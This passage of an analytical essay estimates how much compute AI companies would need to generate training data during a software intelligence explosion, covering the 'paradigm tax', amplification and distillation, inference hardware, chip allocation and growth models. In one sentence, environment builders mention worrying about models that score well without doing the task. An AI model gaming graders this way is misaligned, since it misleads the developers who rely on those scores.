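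Davidson thinks data quality would keep improving past the ceiling. Human experts already build tasks that they can grade but couldn't do themselves, and a successful attempt at such a task is above the ceiling. He adds that data in many areas has been approaching the ceiling for years. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, which he finds plausible, the ceiling's effect is probably small.

That last argument is weaker than it looks. Davidson leans towards thinking the difficulty appears fairly abruptly, when companies can no longer extract data from people and have to construct it. If so, smooth progress up to the ceiling is weak evidence of how hard it would be to go past it.

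### Techniques that no person has written about

Davidson says an explosion starts when a company would make about as much research progress with only AI researchers as with only human ones. He expects those AI researchers to be faster and far more numerous than people but worse at learning from few examples. Language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime.

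This matters little while the AI systems work with familiar techniques. Current models can work with the transformer, the design behind most language models, because they were trained on millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. A technique that an AI system invented last week has only one write-up, so AI researchers that match people on the old techniques could fall behind them on the new ones. Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax", and it also applies to new programming languages and new ways of organising research.

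To teach the next model a new technique properly, a company would have to generate something like the tutorials, forum answers and programs that people wrote for older techniques. Adding only the technique's write-up to the training data wouldn't be enough. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that ordinary further training is ineffective when the collection of documents is small, and proposes generating a larger and more varied set of related text. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) suggests that generated questions and answers may help a model learn to use what it knows as well as store it.

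Davidson describes this as a significant extra burden but doesn't estimate its size. The writing itself would probably take little compute. If the new corpus had 5 million documents of 2,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens, OpenAI could generate it in under two minutes with its estimated capacity. If the generator wrote 100 tokens of reasoning and rejected drafts for each token it kept, the job would take about two and a half hours.

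Worked examples could take much more compute, because showing a new training method in use may require training a model. The table assumes a million examples and the 1.7 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

| Experiments behind each example | Total chip-hours | Time on all of OpenAI's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 chip-hour | 1 million | 35 minutes |
| 100 chip-hours | 100 million | 2.5 days |
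| 1,000 chip-hours | 1 billion | 25 days |

A company that had to do this for one major technique a year would need only a small share of its compute, except perhaps in the case in the last row. If an intelligence explosion produced a technique that important every month, that case would take most of the company's chips.

The company could avoid some of the tax by ignoring promising techniques that its models would struggle to learn, but that would slow research too. It could also improve how its models learn, either in training or from material in the prompt. Once AI systems can learn from as few examples as people do, a good write-up will be enough to teach them a new technique, and the tax will disappear. Davidson doesn't expect AI systems to reach that point until late in the explosion.

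### Why Davidson expects less than a twofold slowdown

Davidson would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. This estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it covers every way worse data could slow research, so it doesn't translate into a share of the company's chips.

Davidson's main reason is that an AI company has complete access to the work its models need to learn, because it does that work itself. If a model is bad at some research task, the company can study how it fails and then write demonstrations, tests or practice environments to fix it. Human experts can help with all of these until well into the explosion. There are also many ways to make models learn better. He thinks a shortage of high-quality web text held progress back in 2025, but that new methods such as reinforcement learning made up for it.

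He gives an example of an explosion that takes 4 months to go from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make every step take 50% longer, the stages take 6 months and 1.5 months. The total rises from 5 months to 7.5, and the second stage is still much faster than the first. The example assumes that data problems slow every stage equally, which would not hold if each new level of ability took more compute per useful token than the one before.

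### Amplification and distillation

Davidson's suggestion that AI systems could think longer to produce better training data has a long history. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, describes it as a cycle of amplification and distillation. A model first uses much more inference compute than usual to get better answers (amplification). A successor then learns through training to give answers of that quality directly (distillation), and the cycle repeats with the successor.

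The best-known success is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind. It began as a neural network with random weights. Given a board position, the network estimated which moves a skilled player would choose and who would win. Two copies then played 25,000 games against each other, using a search program that looked ahead by calling the network thousands of times. Training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the actual winners. This improved the network's first guesses, which improved the next round of search.

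After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and about 1,160 rounds, its Elo rating (a scale also used in chess) was 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. The final network was rated 3,055 without search. So distillation had brought the network itself to a professional level, but search during play still added more than 2,000 points.

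For a language model, amplification could mean reasoning at length, making many attempts, or repeatedly editing a draft. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained its reasoning model o3 on data from many runs of the earlier o1. But he isn't sure the full cycle of amplification and distillation would work for language models. The gains from distillation might level off quickly, each round might need a larger model, or the engineering might take years. He also thought it telling that no company appeared to have used the cycle successfully on a language model as of October 2025. The cycle might work only in fields such as maths and coding, where a program can check the answers, much as the rules of Go determine who has won.

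### The price of one round

To estimate how much compute a round of this cycle takes, we need to know how much extra inference can replace a given amount of training. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared published test results for models trained with different amounts of compute. He concluded that a model trained with a tenth of the compute can reach the same score if it uses about 25 (10^1.4) times as much inference. An earlier Epoch AI analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson put the figure between 10 and 100.

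Suppose a model thinks 25 times as long as usual, so that its answers are as good as those of a model trained with ten times the compute. The developer discards the extra thinking and trains a successor of the same size on the answers. The first model then writes 25 tokens for each one kept, so k is 25. With one pass over the data and no separate checking model, generation takes k/3, or about 8, times as many FLOP as training on the kept tokens. If training runs at 30% utilization and generation at 10%, generation takes 25 times as many chip-hours as training.

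Whether that is a lot depends on how many tokens the successor needs. The table assumes that the original model trained on 36 trillion tokens, and its middle columns compare generation with that entire training run.

| Tokens kept | Tokens generated | Generation FLOP, relative to original run | Generation chip-hours, relative to original run | Time on OpenAI's estimated inference capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
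| 36 trillion | 900 trillion | 8.3 | 25 | 90 days |
| 3.6 trillion | 90 trillion | 0.83 | 2.5 | 9 days |
| 360 billion | 9 trillion | 0.083 | 0.25 | 22 hours |
| 36 billion | 900 billion | 0.008 | 0.025 | 2 hours |

In the first row, the developer generates enough data to train the successor from scratch. Generation and training together take about 9.3 times as many FLOP as the original run. Training a model with ten times the compute of the original run instead would take slightly more FLOP but far fewer chip-hours, so amplification would be the worse choice.

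The developer would probably need much less data than that. A successor can start from the existing model's weights, as each version of AlphaGo Zero did, so it doesn't have to learn language and general knowledge again. If 1% of the original amount of data is enough, generating it takes about 8% of the original run's FLOP and a quarter of its chip-hours.

That calculation probably extends Ruiloba Portilla's estimate too far, because it implies that progress would take implausibly little compute. Three rounds would take less than three days of OpenAI's inference capacity and would be worth a thousandfold increase in training compute, which Davidson and Houlden equate with three years of progress.

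The estimate is shaky, partly because he took it from a single score, 70% on a set of difficult science questions. His token counts are 1.6 million for the models with less training and 111,300 for those with more, a ratio of 14, not 25. At that ratio, generation would take about 5 times as many FLOP as training on the kept tokens. With the range from Villalobos and Atkinson, it would take between 3 and 33 times as many. He also counts tokens instead of FLOP, although a model trained with less compute is often smaller and needs less compute for each token.

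A bigger problem is that he measured how well models answer questions, while a round of amplification depends on how much a successor learns from the answers. The successor may not absorb the whole improvement. The calculation also assumes that the useful answer is as long as the model's normal output and that all the extra thinking is discarded. A developer who also trained on the reasoning would keep more tokens from the same generation, but the successor would then learn to think at length instead of answering directly.

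A developer also cannot achieve an arbitrarily large improvement in one round. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stop rising beyond a certain number of tokens, so going from 25 times as much thinking to 625 times might not bring a second tenfold gain. For the gains to continue, each successor would have to benefit from extra thinking as much as its predecessor did.

Extra thinking may also be a poor substitute for training compute in AI research. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one of which had taken about nine times as much compute to train. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token of thinking on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on a test of using tools to help customers. If AI research resembles the scientific programming test, a weaker model would need more extra thinking than average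 to catch up, and might never do so.

### What would reduce the need

Better sample efficiency, or learning more from each example, would help most, because models would need fewer examples and new techniques would be easier to teach them. The human brain shows that far better sample efficiency is possible, but it is unclear how quickly models are approaching it. Davidson says he doesn't know how much the sample efficiency of language model training has improved, and Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, cites two researchers who attribute most past efficiency gains to better data.

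Inference is also getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests has been falling by a median factor of 73 a year. A company in a software intelligence explosion would get only part of this decline, since some of it comes from better hardware. The estimate also applies only to a fixed level of ability. A company that wants better data than any that exists has to run its best model for a long time, and each new best model may cost as much to run as the last.

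Part of the saving comes from smaller models, but they reduce the compute needed for data generation less than one might expect. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months, relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, while training on more tokens to compensate. Halving a model's size while keeping training compute constant means training it on twice as many tokens. If the model generates all of those tokens itself, each one takes half as much compute, so the total compute for generating them stays the same.

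The records of the research itself may be the source of data that needs the least extra compute. AI researchers write out their reasoning, code and results as they work, so the company has already run the inference. If a tenth of OpenAI's estimated capacity ran AI researchers, they would write about a trillion tokens a day, or 36 trillion in 36 days. These logs would also include examples of new techniques in use, which the write-ups lack. SemiAnalysis reports that AI companies already keep the logs of earlier training runs and feed them back into later stages of training. Raw logs would be repetitive, though, and on average no better than the model that wrote them, so the company would have to find the unusually good ones.

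### What would increase it

Harder tasks take more tokens per attempt. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues estimated that attempts at the tasks leading companies trained on averaged around 100,000 tokens, and expected the average to reach half a million within a year. At half a million tokens per attempt, 64 attempts would take 32 million tokens per task, so one training run on a million tasks would take more than three days of OpenAI's estimated capacity. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a model may write millions of tokens before it receives a score.

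Harder tasks also have lower success rates. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want tasks a model can solve at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. At half a million tokens per attempt, one success in 128 attempts takes 64 million tokens. If the developer keeps only the successes as demonstrations, and failures are as long as successes, k is 128, about five times as high as in the amplification example. Longer attempts alone don't raise k if the developer trains on the whole transcript, because the kept example gets longer too.

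Unlike most maths and programming tasks, AI research also takes compute for experiments, because testing a training method means training a model with it. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single code run averages nearly 200 seconds on standard machine learning tasks. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a task, writing 32 million tokens in total, and runs code 20 times in each attempt, using one AI chip per run. The runs would take about 71 chip-hours. At the speed of the SYNTH pipeline, a model with 12 billion parameters could write the tokens in about 2.5 chip-hours.

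Zhou and colleagues avoided most of this by having AI systems invent new tasks with the same structure as real ones but only 50–200 training examples each, which cut the average run to under 15 seconds. At that speed, the runs in the example above would take about 5 chip-hours instead of 71. Models that practised on these tasks won 20–67% more medals on a standard set of machine learning competitions than models trained to imitate solutions. But many important questions in AI research are about large training runs, and researchers can't answer those with a dataset of 200 examples.

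### Whether AI systems could make data for AI research

Some sceptics doubt that compute could produce the necessary data at all. Reed's argument is mainly about fields such as medicine and management, which he thinks models can learn only by being used in the real economy. He makes an exception for coding, partly because a company like Anthropic uses its own models and so has a supply of real problems.

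He is less optimistic about automating AI research as a whole. According to Transformer, the tacit skills he has in mind include choosing promising ideas, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. He suspects that even if experts recorded everything they did, a company would first need months of recordings, its first attempt to use them would fail, and such delays could add several years. He expects automated researchers to be especially bad at inventing new paradigms.

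People who build training environments describe a more practical limit. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs sells environments to leading AI companies, told Transformer that there are too few top experts to hire, and that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop". A founder who spoke to Barber and Denain said that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Their interviewees worried most about models that score well without doing the task, and said that a grader takes many rounds of correction. Erdil and colleagues argue that mass-produced tasks waste the compute that companies use to train on them. All these people know the work well, but Erdil and colleagues' company sells carefully made tasks, so they benefit if customers agree.

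Davidson accepts much of this for the years before an explosion, agreeing that there is little data showing good research judgement and that companies might have to build training data for most parts of the research process. But on his definition the explosion starts only when AI researchers are already as productive as human ones, so by then the company must have solved these problems or found ways around them. People could keep doing the parts that AI systems had too little data to learn. If they didn't, the AI systems would have to make up for the missing data with constant checking and huge amounts of thinking, which would take even more inference compute.

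This answers Reed's point about existing skills better than his point about new paradigms. A research system that has learned good judgement about today's methods may have poor judgement about the methods that replace them, and would need experience with them to improve. Davidson's paradigm tax is a milder version of the same worry. He told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way", but spending more money on a long experiment doesn't make it finish sooner.

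Some evidence suggests that AI systems can build the practice tasks themselves, or at least small ones. In 2025, Redwood Research thought they would struggle to make high-quality environments mostly on their own. In *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026), GPT-5 has since created small machine learning research tasks without human help. It started with 1,000 topics and produced 555 working tasks, each with a starting program, an automatic score and, where needed, a real dataset. GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times, with one chip reserved for each attempt. This produced about 34,000 transcripts, of which Cai and colleagues kept 17,000. Training on those raised the scores of three smaller models by 6–9% on a separate set of research tasks.

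These students learned from a much stronger model, which a company at the frontier wouldn't have. When Cai and colleagues used a weaker teacher with 32 billion parameters, they kept 35% of its transcripts instead of half, and two of the students improved by only about 3%. The weaker teacher also produced fewer transcripts, which may explain part of the difference. Even GPT-5 never beat the starting program on 195 of the 555 tasks, so more attempts of the same kind would probably have produced few good demonstrations for those tasks.

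## Whether generation, training and experiments can use the same chips

Generating data takes chip time away from training or experiments only if the same chips could do that work. Most AI chips can do all three jobs, but not equally well. Generating tokens relies mainly on a chip's memory, while training relies mainly on its arithmetic units and the network connecting it to other chips.

### Why writing text and training strain different hardware

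A chip stores a model's weights in memory and has to move them to its arithmetic units before it can calculate with them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models each stage of inference as taking as long as the slower of two jobs, moving the data or doing the arithmetic.

When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens together, so the chip reads each weight from memory once and uses it many times. The speed of this step depends on how fast the chip does arithmetic. When the model generates text, each token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to read the weights again for every token. It also has to read the KV cache, a store of earlier results that saves the model from reprocessing the whole text at each step. Generation speed therefore depends on memory bandwidth (how fast the chip can read its memory), and the arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

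Operators reduce the waiting by handling many requests at once (batching), so that one pass over the weights produces a token for every request.

Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, running on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. The model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token, and takes up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read the whole model in 0.87 milliseconds at its peak bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second, while the arithmetic for one token would take less than a ten-thousandth of a millisecond.

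Real racks are slower. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs and found that they reached about 30% of peak bandwidth and lost about 5 milliseconds per step to other delays, such as communication between chips. If each of B requests has about 8,500 tokens of text in its KV cache, then:

time per step = 5 ms + (500 GB + 0.28 GB × B) / 173 TB per second

For a single request, the rack has to read only the active parameters, which take up about 16 gigabytes. The table excludes the time spent processing prompts.

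| Requests at once | Time per step | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each request | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 ms | 196 | 196 | 0.002% |
| 100 | 8.1 ms | 12,400 | 124 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5 ms | 105,000 | 105 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 24 ms | 415,000 | 41 | 3.7% |

With 10,000 requests at once, the rack generates about 2,100 times as much text per second as with one, but each request runs at about a fifth of the speed. That slowdown might bother a person waiting for an answer, but it wouldn't matter to a company rewriting web pages.

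Benchmarks of real hardware show the same pattern. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks generated a total of 804 tokens per second when handling 5 requests at once and 48,929 when handling 1,536. The speed of each request fell from 161 tokens per second to 32.

Even the largest batch in the table leaves more than 96% of the rack's arithmetic capacity unused. Reading prompts can use more of it. Epoch AI estimates that the rack could write 400,000 tokens per second while reading eight times as many, which would raise the share in use to about 32%. But a generator that reasons at length from a short prompt has little to read, which probably explains much of the low utilization in published data pipelines.

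Training is more like processing a prompt than generating text, because the whole text already exists. The chips can therefore process many tokens each time they load the weights from memory, which is why training runs commonly reach 30–40% utilization.

Training also needs a fast network. When many copies of a model train on different parts of the data, they have to combine their weight updates before the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters, the updates come to about 2 terabytes at two bytes each. Over the internet connections that Prime Intellect used to send out new weights for INTELLECT-2, one such exchange would take seven and a half hours, and a large run has many thousands of steps. (Some training methods exchange updates much less often.)

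Generating text with a large model needs fast links too, but only among the chips that share one copy of the model. Nexithon Technologies reports an Epoch AI estimate that a chip in a GB300 NVL72 rack has about 1.9 times the inference capacity of a B300 in a server that links only eight chips, even though the two use the same silicon. Separate racks hardly need to communicate, because each can work on its own requests.

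### What Epoch AI's inference index changes

The usual way to add up different chips is to convert them to H100 equivalents, which ignores their memory and network links. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the number of H100 equivalents in a chip is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of an H100.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced an index that does include them. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index puts a GB300 at about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agentic inference, in which a model uses tools over many steps and carries a long history. The GB300's peak 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times that of an H100.

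Memory capacity probably explains much of the gap. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, and Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 of them. A request with 128,000 tokens of history needs about 4.5 gigabytes of KV cache, so the server has room for 31 requests, or about 4 per chip. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes. With one copy of the model, it has room for about 4,500 requests, or 62 per chip, so it can run much larger batches.

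When long conversations fill a chip's memory, operators have to move KV caches to slower storage, which SemiAnalysis says includes ordinary memory and solid-state drives. WEKA and Nebius tested this with recorded coding sessions on a server with eight B300s. According to Nexithon Technologies, adding shared storage raised output per chip-hour 3.7 times, because 60% of the prompt-reading work had gone into recomputing results that the system had already produced and lost. So a company with a fixed stock of AI chips might be able to generate more with them by buying drives.

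Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the index with chip sales data and found that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. Each unit of compute therefore provided almost 80% more inference capacity than a year earlier. If agentic generation had grown only as fast as compute, it would have needed a little over half its previous share of inference capacity. A company that stopped adding chips would keep the benefit of its existing chips, but its hardware mix would stop improving.

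Treating compute as one pool can be misleading. By these figures, a company that spends 20% of its H100 equivalents on agentic data generation gets about ten times as much data if those chips are GB300s as it does if they are H100s. The figures also suggest that the common plan of generating data on old chips and training on new ones can assign chips to the wrong jobs. Suppose a company has 1,000 H100s and 100 GB300s. The table measures each job relative to what one H100 can do.

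| Arrangement | Agentic generation | Training |
|---|---|---|
| H100s generate, GB300s train | 1,000 | 250 |
| GB300s generate, H100s train | 2,500 | 1,000 |

The second arrangement gives the company more of both, assuming the H100s are in one well-connected cluster and peak arithmetic is a fair measure of training speed. Real training runs may differ, since their speed also depends on memory and software.

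By the same calculation, OpenAI could do little agentic generation on its older chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) implies that at the end of 2025, excluding the oldest chip models, OpenAI had about 1.5 Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) for every newer Blackwell chip. The Hopper chips made up about 37% of its compute. If every Blackwell chip had the GB300's 25-fold advantage, the Hopper chips would have made up only 6% of its agentic inference capacity. Their true share was probably higher, because many of the Blackwell chips were GB200s, which have less memory than GB300s, and some of the Hopper chips were H200s, which have more memory than H100s.

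Older chips compare better with newer ones when the generation is simpler. A small model that rewrites short documents fits easily on one H100, so memory capacity matters much less. A GB300 reads its memory about 2.4 times as fast as an H100, which is close to its advantage in arithmetic, so H100 equivalents are a reasonable measure for this kind of data.

### One pool or several

Companies use the same types of chips to generate data and to train models, as Reflection and the Allen Institute for AI did in reinforcement learning. Amazon's Trainium line is named for training, but EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Trainium3 narrowly beat a GB300 rack on an agentic inference test and delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar.

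Generation, training and experiments may need the same power even if they run on separate chips. Artificial Analysis ranks inference systems by how many agents they can run per megawatt, because the power supply increasingly limits AI capacity. At a site that is already using all its power, a company can turn on more inference chips only by turning something else off.

A company that orders chips for inference also has less to spend on chips for training, and both kinds usually need high-bandwidth memory, which only a few manufacturers make. So in the long run, generation and training share one budget even if no chip ever does both. But an intelligence explosion might last only months, and the company would have bought its chips before the explosion began.

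Some of those purchases may be of little use for training. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* describes Google's TPU 8i as an inference-only chip. OpenAI also has its own inference chip, Jalapeño. *AI AgentInference & Performance* (2026) covers the chip's first benchmark results, from August 2026.

Other systems divide inference itself between chips. Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) covers a plan, announced on 1 December, to process prompts on Nvidia's GB300s and generate the output on Cerebras's CS-3s. The companies have not published benchmarks. According to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, splitting the work this way can get much more out of the same hardware without changing its peak speed. The more specialised a chip is for generating output, the less training a company gives up by using it to generate data.

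But generating data on inference-only chips leaves less capacity for other inference, including running the AI researchers. During an explosion, a company might value their work more than a slightly larger training run.

Whether generation, training and experiments can use the same chips also depends on where the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. No company could easily devote all of its compute to one training run.

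Anthropic, for example, uses several types of chips across different sites. Epoch AI estimates that its largest known site, an Amazon campus in Indiana, has about 470,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly 40% of Anthropic's total. That site uses only Amazon's Trainium2 chips. An Amazon site in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also uses, has about 200,000 H100 equivalents. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs elsewhere, and in 2026 it also agreed to rent SpaceX's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents.

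Training one model across these sites would require very fast connections between them and software that gets the same results from three families of chips. Each site needs only a copy of the model and a supply of tasks to generate data. The text it sends back is tiny compared with the data that sites would exchange in training. A trillion tokens take up a few terabytes, about as much as one or two exchanges of weight updates for a trillion-parameter model.

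A company could therefore run its largest training job at its biggest site and generate data everywhere else. Whether this displaces useful work depends on how the other sites would otherwise have been used.

### The reserve in customer serving

An AI company could most easily generate extra training data on the chips that serve its customers. These chips already run the company's models, often with the long contexts that agentic data generation involves, so the company would not have to redesign anything.

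Some of the chips that serve customers are idle for part of the day, because a company needs enough chips for its busiest hours and customers use fewer of them at night. Suppose that 40% of a company's chips serve customers and that a third of those are idle on average. Using the idle time would give the company about 13% of its total chip-hours for generation, without affecting customers. Rewriting documents suits this idle time because it can stop and start at any time. Rollouts suit it less well, since a training run may have to wait for them or discard them once they are stale.

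But companies are already trying to close these gaps. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has lowered usage limits at peak hours and encouraged customers to use its models at other times. Experiments could also use any remaining idle time.

A company could go further and serve fewer customers. Suppose it has 100 units of compute, with 40 serving customers and 20 generating data. Moving all 40 to generation would triple the compute for generation to 60 units, without taking any from training or experiments. That is less than two doublings, and the company could do it only once. Any further increase would have to take compute from training or experiments.

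Cloud providers use some inference chips to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI points out that the developers may be unable to reassign those chips to research. It estimates that such chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total compute in 2025. About 40% of Anthropic's compute spending that year went to inference, so around a quarter of its inference compute may have been unavailable for research.

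A company that diverted chips from serving customers would lose a lot of revenue. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, as EconoTimes reports, while less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute expense went to serving customers. Each dollar of compute spent on customers therefore brought in more than $5 of revenue. A small diversion would lose less than that per dollar, because a company would start with its least profitable users, as OpenAI could by restricting free accounts first.

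Anthropic could probably afford to turn customers away for a while. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash at $131 billion, which would pay for more than three years of compute at its third-quarter rate of almost $10 billion a quarter. But Anthropic has also committed to roughly $800 billion of future compute, and investors might not keep funding a company that turned its customers away. Still, Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan built around AI systems improving AI systems, which would give Anthropic a reason to accept the loss.

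A shortage of inference capacity would make the reserve more expensive to use. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200s and GB300s could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second running a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the prompts. Its estimates of demand ranged from 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. Capacity would be plentiful if most prompts were short, but perhaps far too small if most were as long as those of coding agents.

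| | Short prompts | Medium prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read for each 1,000 written | 8,000 | 25,000 | 128,000 |
| Possible output, tokens per second | 20 billion | 6 billion | 500 million |

The low figure for long prompts is somewhat pessimistic because Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange, while an agent can reuse much of its KV cache from one step to the next.

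Demand also seems to be growing faster than supply. For a fixed model size, Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year and estimates that demand is growing around 10-fold, though it warns that the evidence on demand is poor. Even if capacity kept growing at the 4.6-fold rate Li found for agentic work, demand would more than double relative to supply each year. Companies would then have fewer idle chips and would lose more revenue for each chip they took away from customers.

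Better software, however, could reduce the number of chips needed to serve customers. If a company could serve the same customers with a model that took a tenth of the compute, it could free 90% of those chips. In practice, cheaper and better models attract more use, so the company would have to turn down new business to keep the chips for itself. That is an easier decision than cutting off existing customers, and the company could make it repeatedly if software improved greatly during an explosion. Although the one-time limit would still apply to the number of chips, better software would let the same chips produce more tokens.

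### What generation displaces

Once a company has used its idle chips and diverted as much compute from customers as it is willing to, generating more data leaves less compute for other research and development. One way to estimate the effect is to assume that the company cuts all those other uses by the same proportion.

If a fifth of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to generating data, Epoch AI's figures imply that final training runs made up about 13% of the remaining R&D compute spending. Any extra generation would therefore have taken about an eighth of its compute from final training runs. Dean's forecast for late 2027 gives a similar share, 12%, if three-quarters of post-training compute goes to rollouts and rollouts count as generation. Besides the compute taken from final training runs, about three-quarters of the compute for extra generation would then come from experiments,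 and the rest from running AI researchers.

His shares for 2024 would instead put 85% of the burden on training, but that figure depends on his 4% share for experiments, which may be much too low.

Companies would try to protect a large training run that was already under way, and chips at smaller sites could not contribute much to it anyway. Extra generation would therefore take less compute from training than if companies cut every use in proportion. But if the newest chips are much better for agentic generation and also form the main training cluster, a company might move some of them to generation. A reasonable guess is that between a tenth and a quarter of the compute for extra generation would come from large training runs, and most of the rest from experiments.

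Experiments are the easiest work for data generation to displace because they can run almost anywhere that generation can. Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement learning setup for an 8-billion-parameter model used only 80 chips. A site too small or too isolated for a leading company's next big model could run hundreds of experiments like that, but any chips it uses to generate data are unavailable for them.

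The company could reduce the conflict by matching jobs to chips. Trial runs of pre-training on small models suit H100s, which would leave more GB300s for generation. This works less well for reinforcement learning experiments, which spend most of their chip time generating rollouts and so need the same memory as data generation. It doesn't work for testing whether an idea still helps at close to full scale, because that requires the main cluster.

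## How data generation changes models of the feedback loop

A company that took chips from experiments to generate data would do research more slowly. That alone wouldn't prevent a software intelligence explosion, because progress can start more slowly and still accelerate. Growth models help distinguish cases where data generation only delays the explosion from cases where progress never accelerates.

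### The standard model

The simplest version has two equations. A is the level of software, R is all the research done so far, and k is a constant:

A = R^r

dR/dt = kA

In the first equation, software doubles r times each time R doubles. The second equation applies once AI systems do all the research. Research then speeds up in proportion to A, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones.

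If r is 1.25, software improves about 2.4-fold each time total research doubles. The next doubling takes twice as much research, but the AI researchers work 2.4 times as fast, so they finish it in 16% less time. If r is 0.8, software improves only 1.7-fold, and the next doubling takes 15% longer.

Combining the two equations gives:

growth rate of software = rk × A^(1 − 1/r)

When r is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves. It doubles each time software has doubled N times, where:

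N = r / (r − 1)

If r is 1.25, the pace of progress doubles after five software doublings (N = 5), or a 32-fold improvement. Taken literally, the equations make software infinite after a time equal to N divided by the initial growth rate. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this, since software would run into some limit first. But the time to infinity is a convenient measure of how long an explosion would last. If software starts out doubling every month and r is 1.25, that time is about seven months.

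Estimates of r are mostly a little above 1, with wide uncertainty. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, and calculate that at those values progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. Davidson and Houlden use a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They raised an initial estimate of 1.4 for image recognition to about 4, because better training methods make models more capable as well as reduce the compute they need, and post-training improves them further. They then cut it to 1.2, partly because a company with a fixed stock of chips can't keep running more experiments or trying ideas at larger scales.

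Davidson and Houlden's full model accelerates more gradually than the simple one. AI researchers working in parallel duplicate some work and share the same chips for experiments, so doubling their number speeds up progress by only about 23%. With these median values, the pace doubles after 20 software doublings, compared with six in the simple formula when r is 1.2. (Elsewhere in the paper, they use five as a rough median.) The threshold for acceleration is still an r of 1, so the simple model is enough to show which kinds of compute requirements for generating data matter.

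### Where existing models put compute and data

None of the main models gives data generation its own share of the chips. They differ in which uses of compute they do include.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) hold hardware constant and count techniques for getting high-quality data as part of software. Davidson and Houlden also count data as part of software, but concede that this may be too aggressive because a company might have to spend significant compute on generating good data, which wasn't necessary in the past. In a footnote, they suggest treating synthetic data as a way to get more out of a fixed amount of training compute.

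Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* separates training, inference and research compute. Inference compute runs the AI researchers, and research compute runs their experiments. The company also needs compute to generate training data, but the equations don't include this use.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the narrowest definition of compute. Its model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. Tadepalli leaves other uses of compute, and how a company would divide its chips among them, to future research.

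AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two earlier models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE. In both, research inputs depend on the number of tasks AI systems have automated, the compute for experiments and the compute for running the automation.

| Model | What research compute does | How data enters |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Runs experiments | As part of software |
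| Whitfill and Wu | Runs AI researchers and experiments | Not included |
| Tadepalli | Runs AI researchers | Not included |
| Full Takeoff Model and GATE | Runs AI researchers and experiments | Not a research input |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Runs AI researchers and experiments | As an input to capabilities, paid for by economic output |

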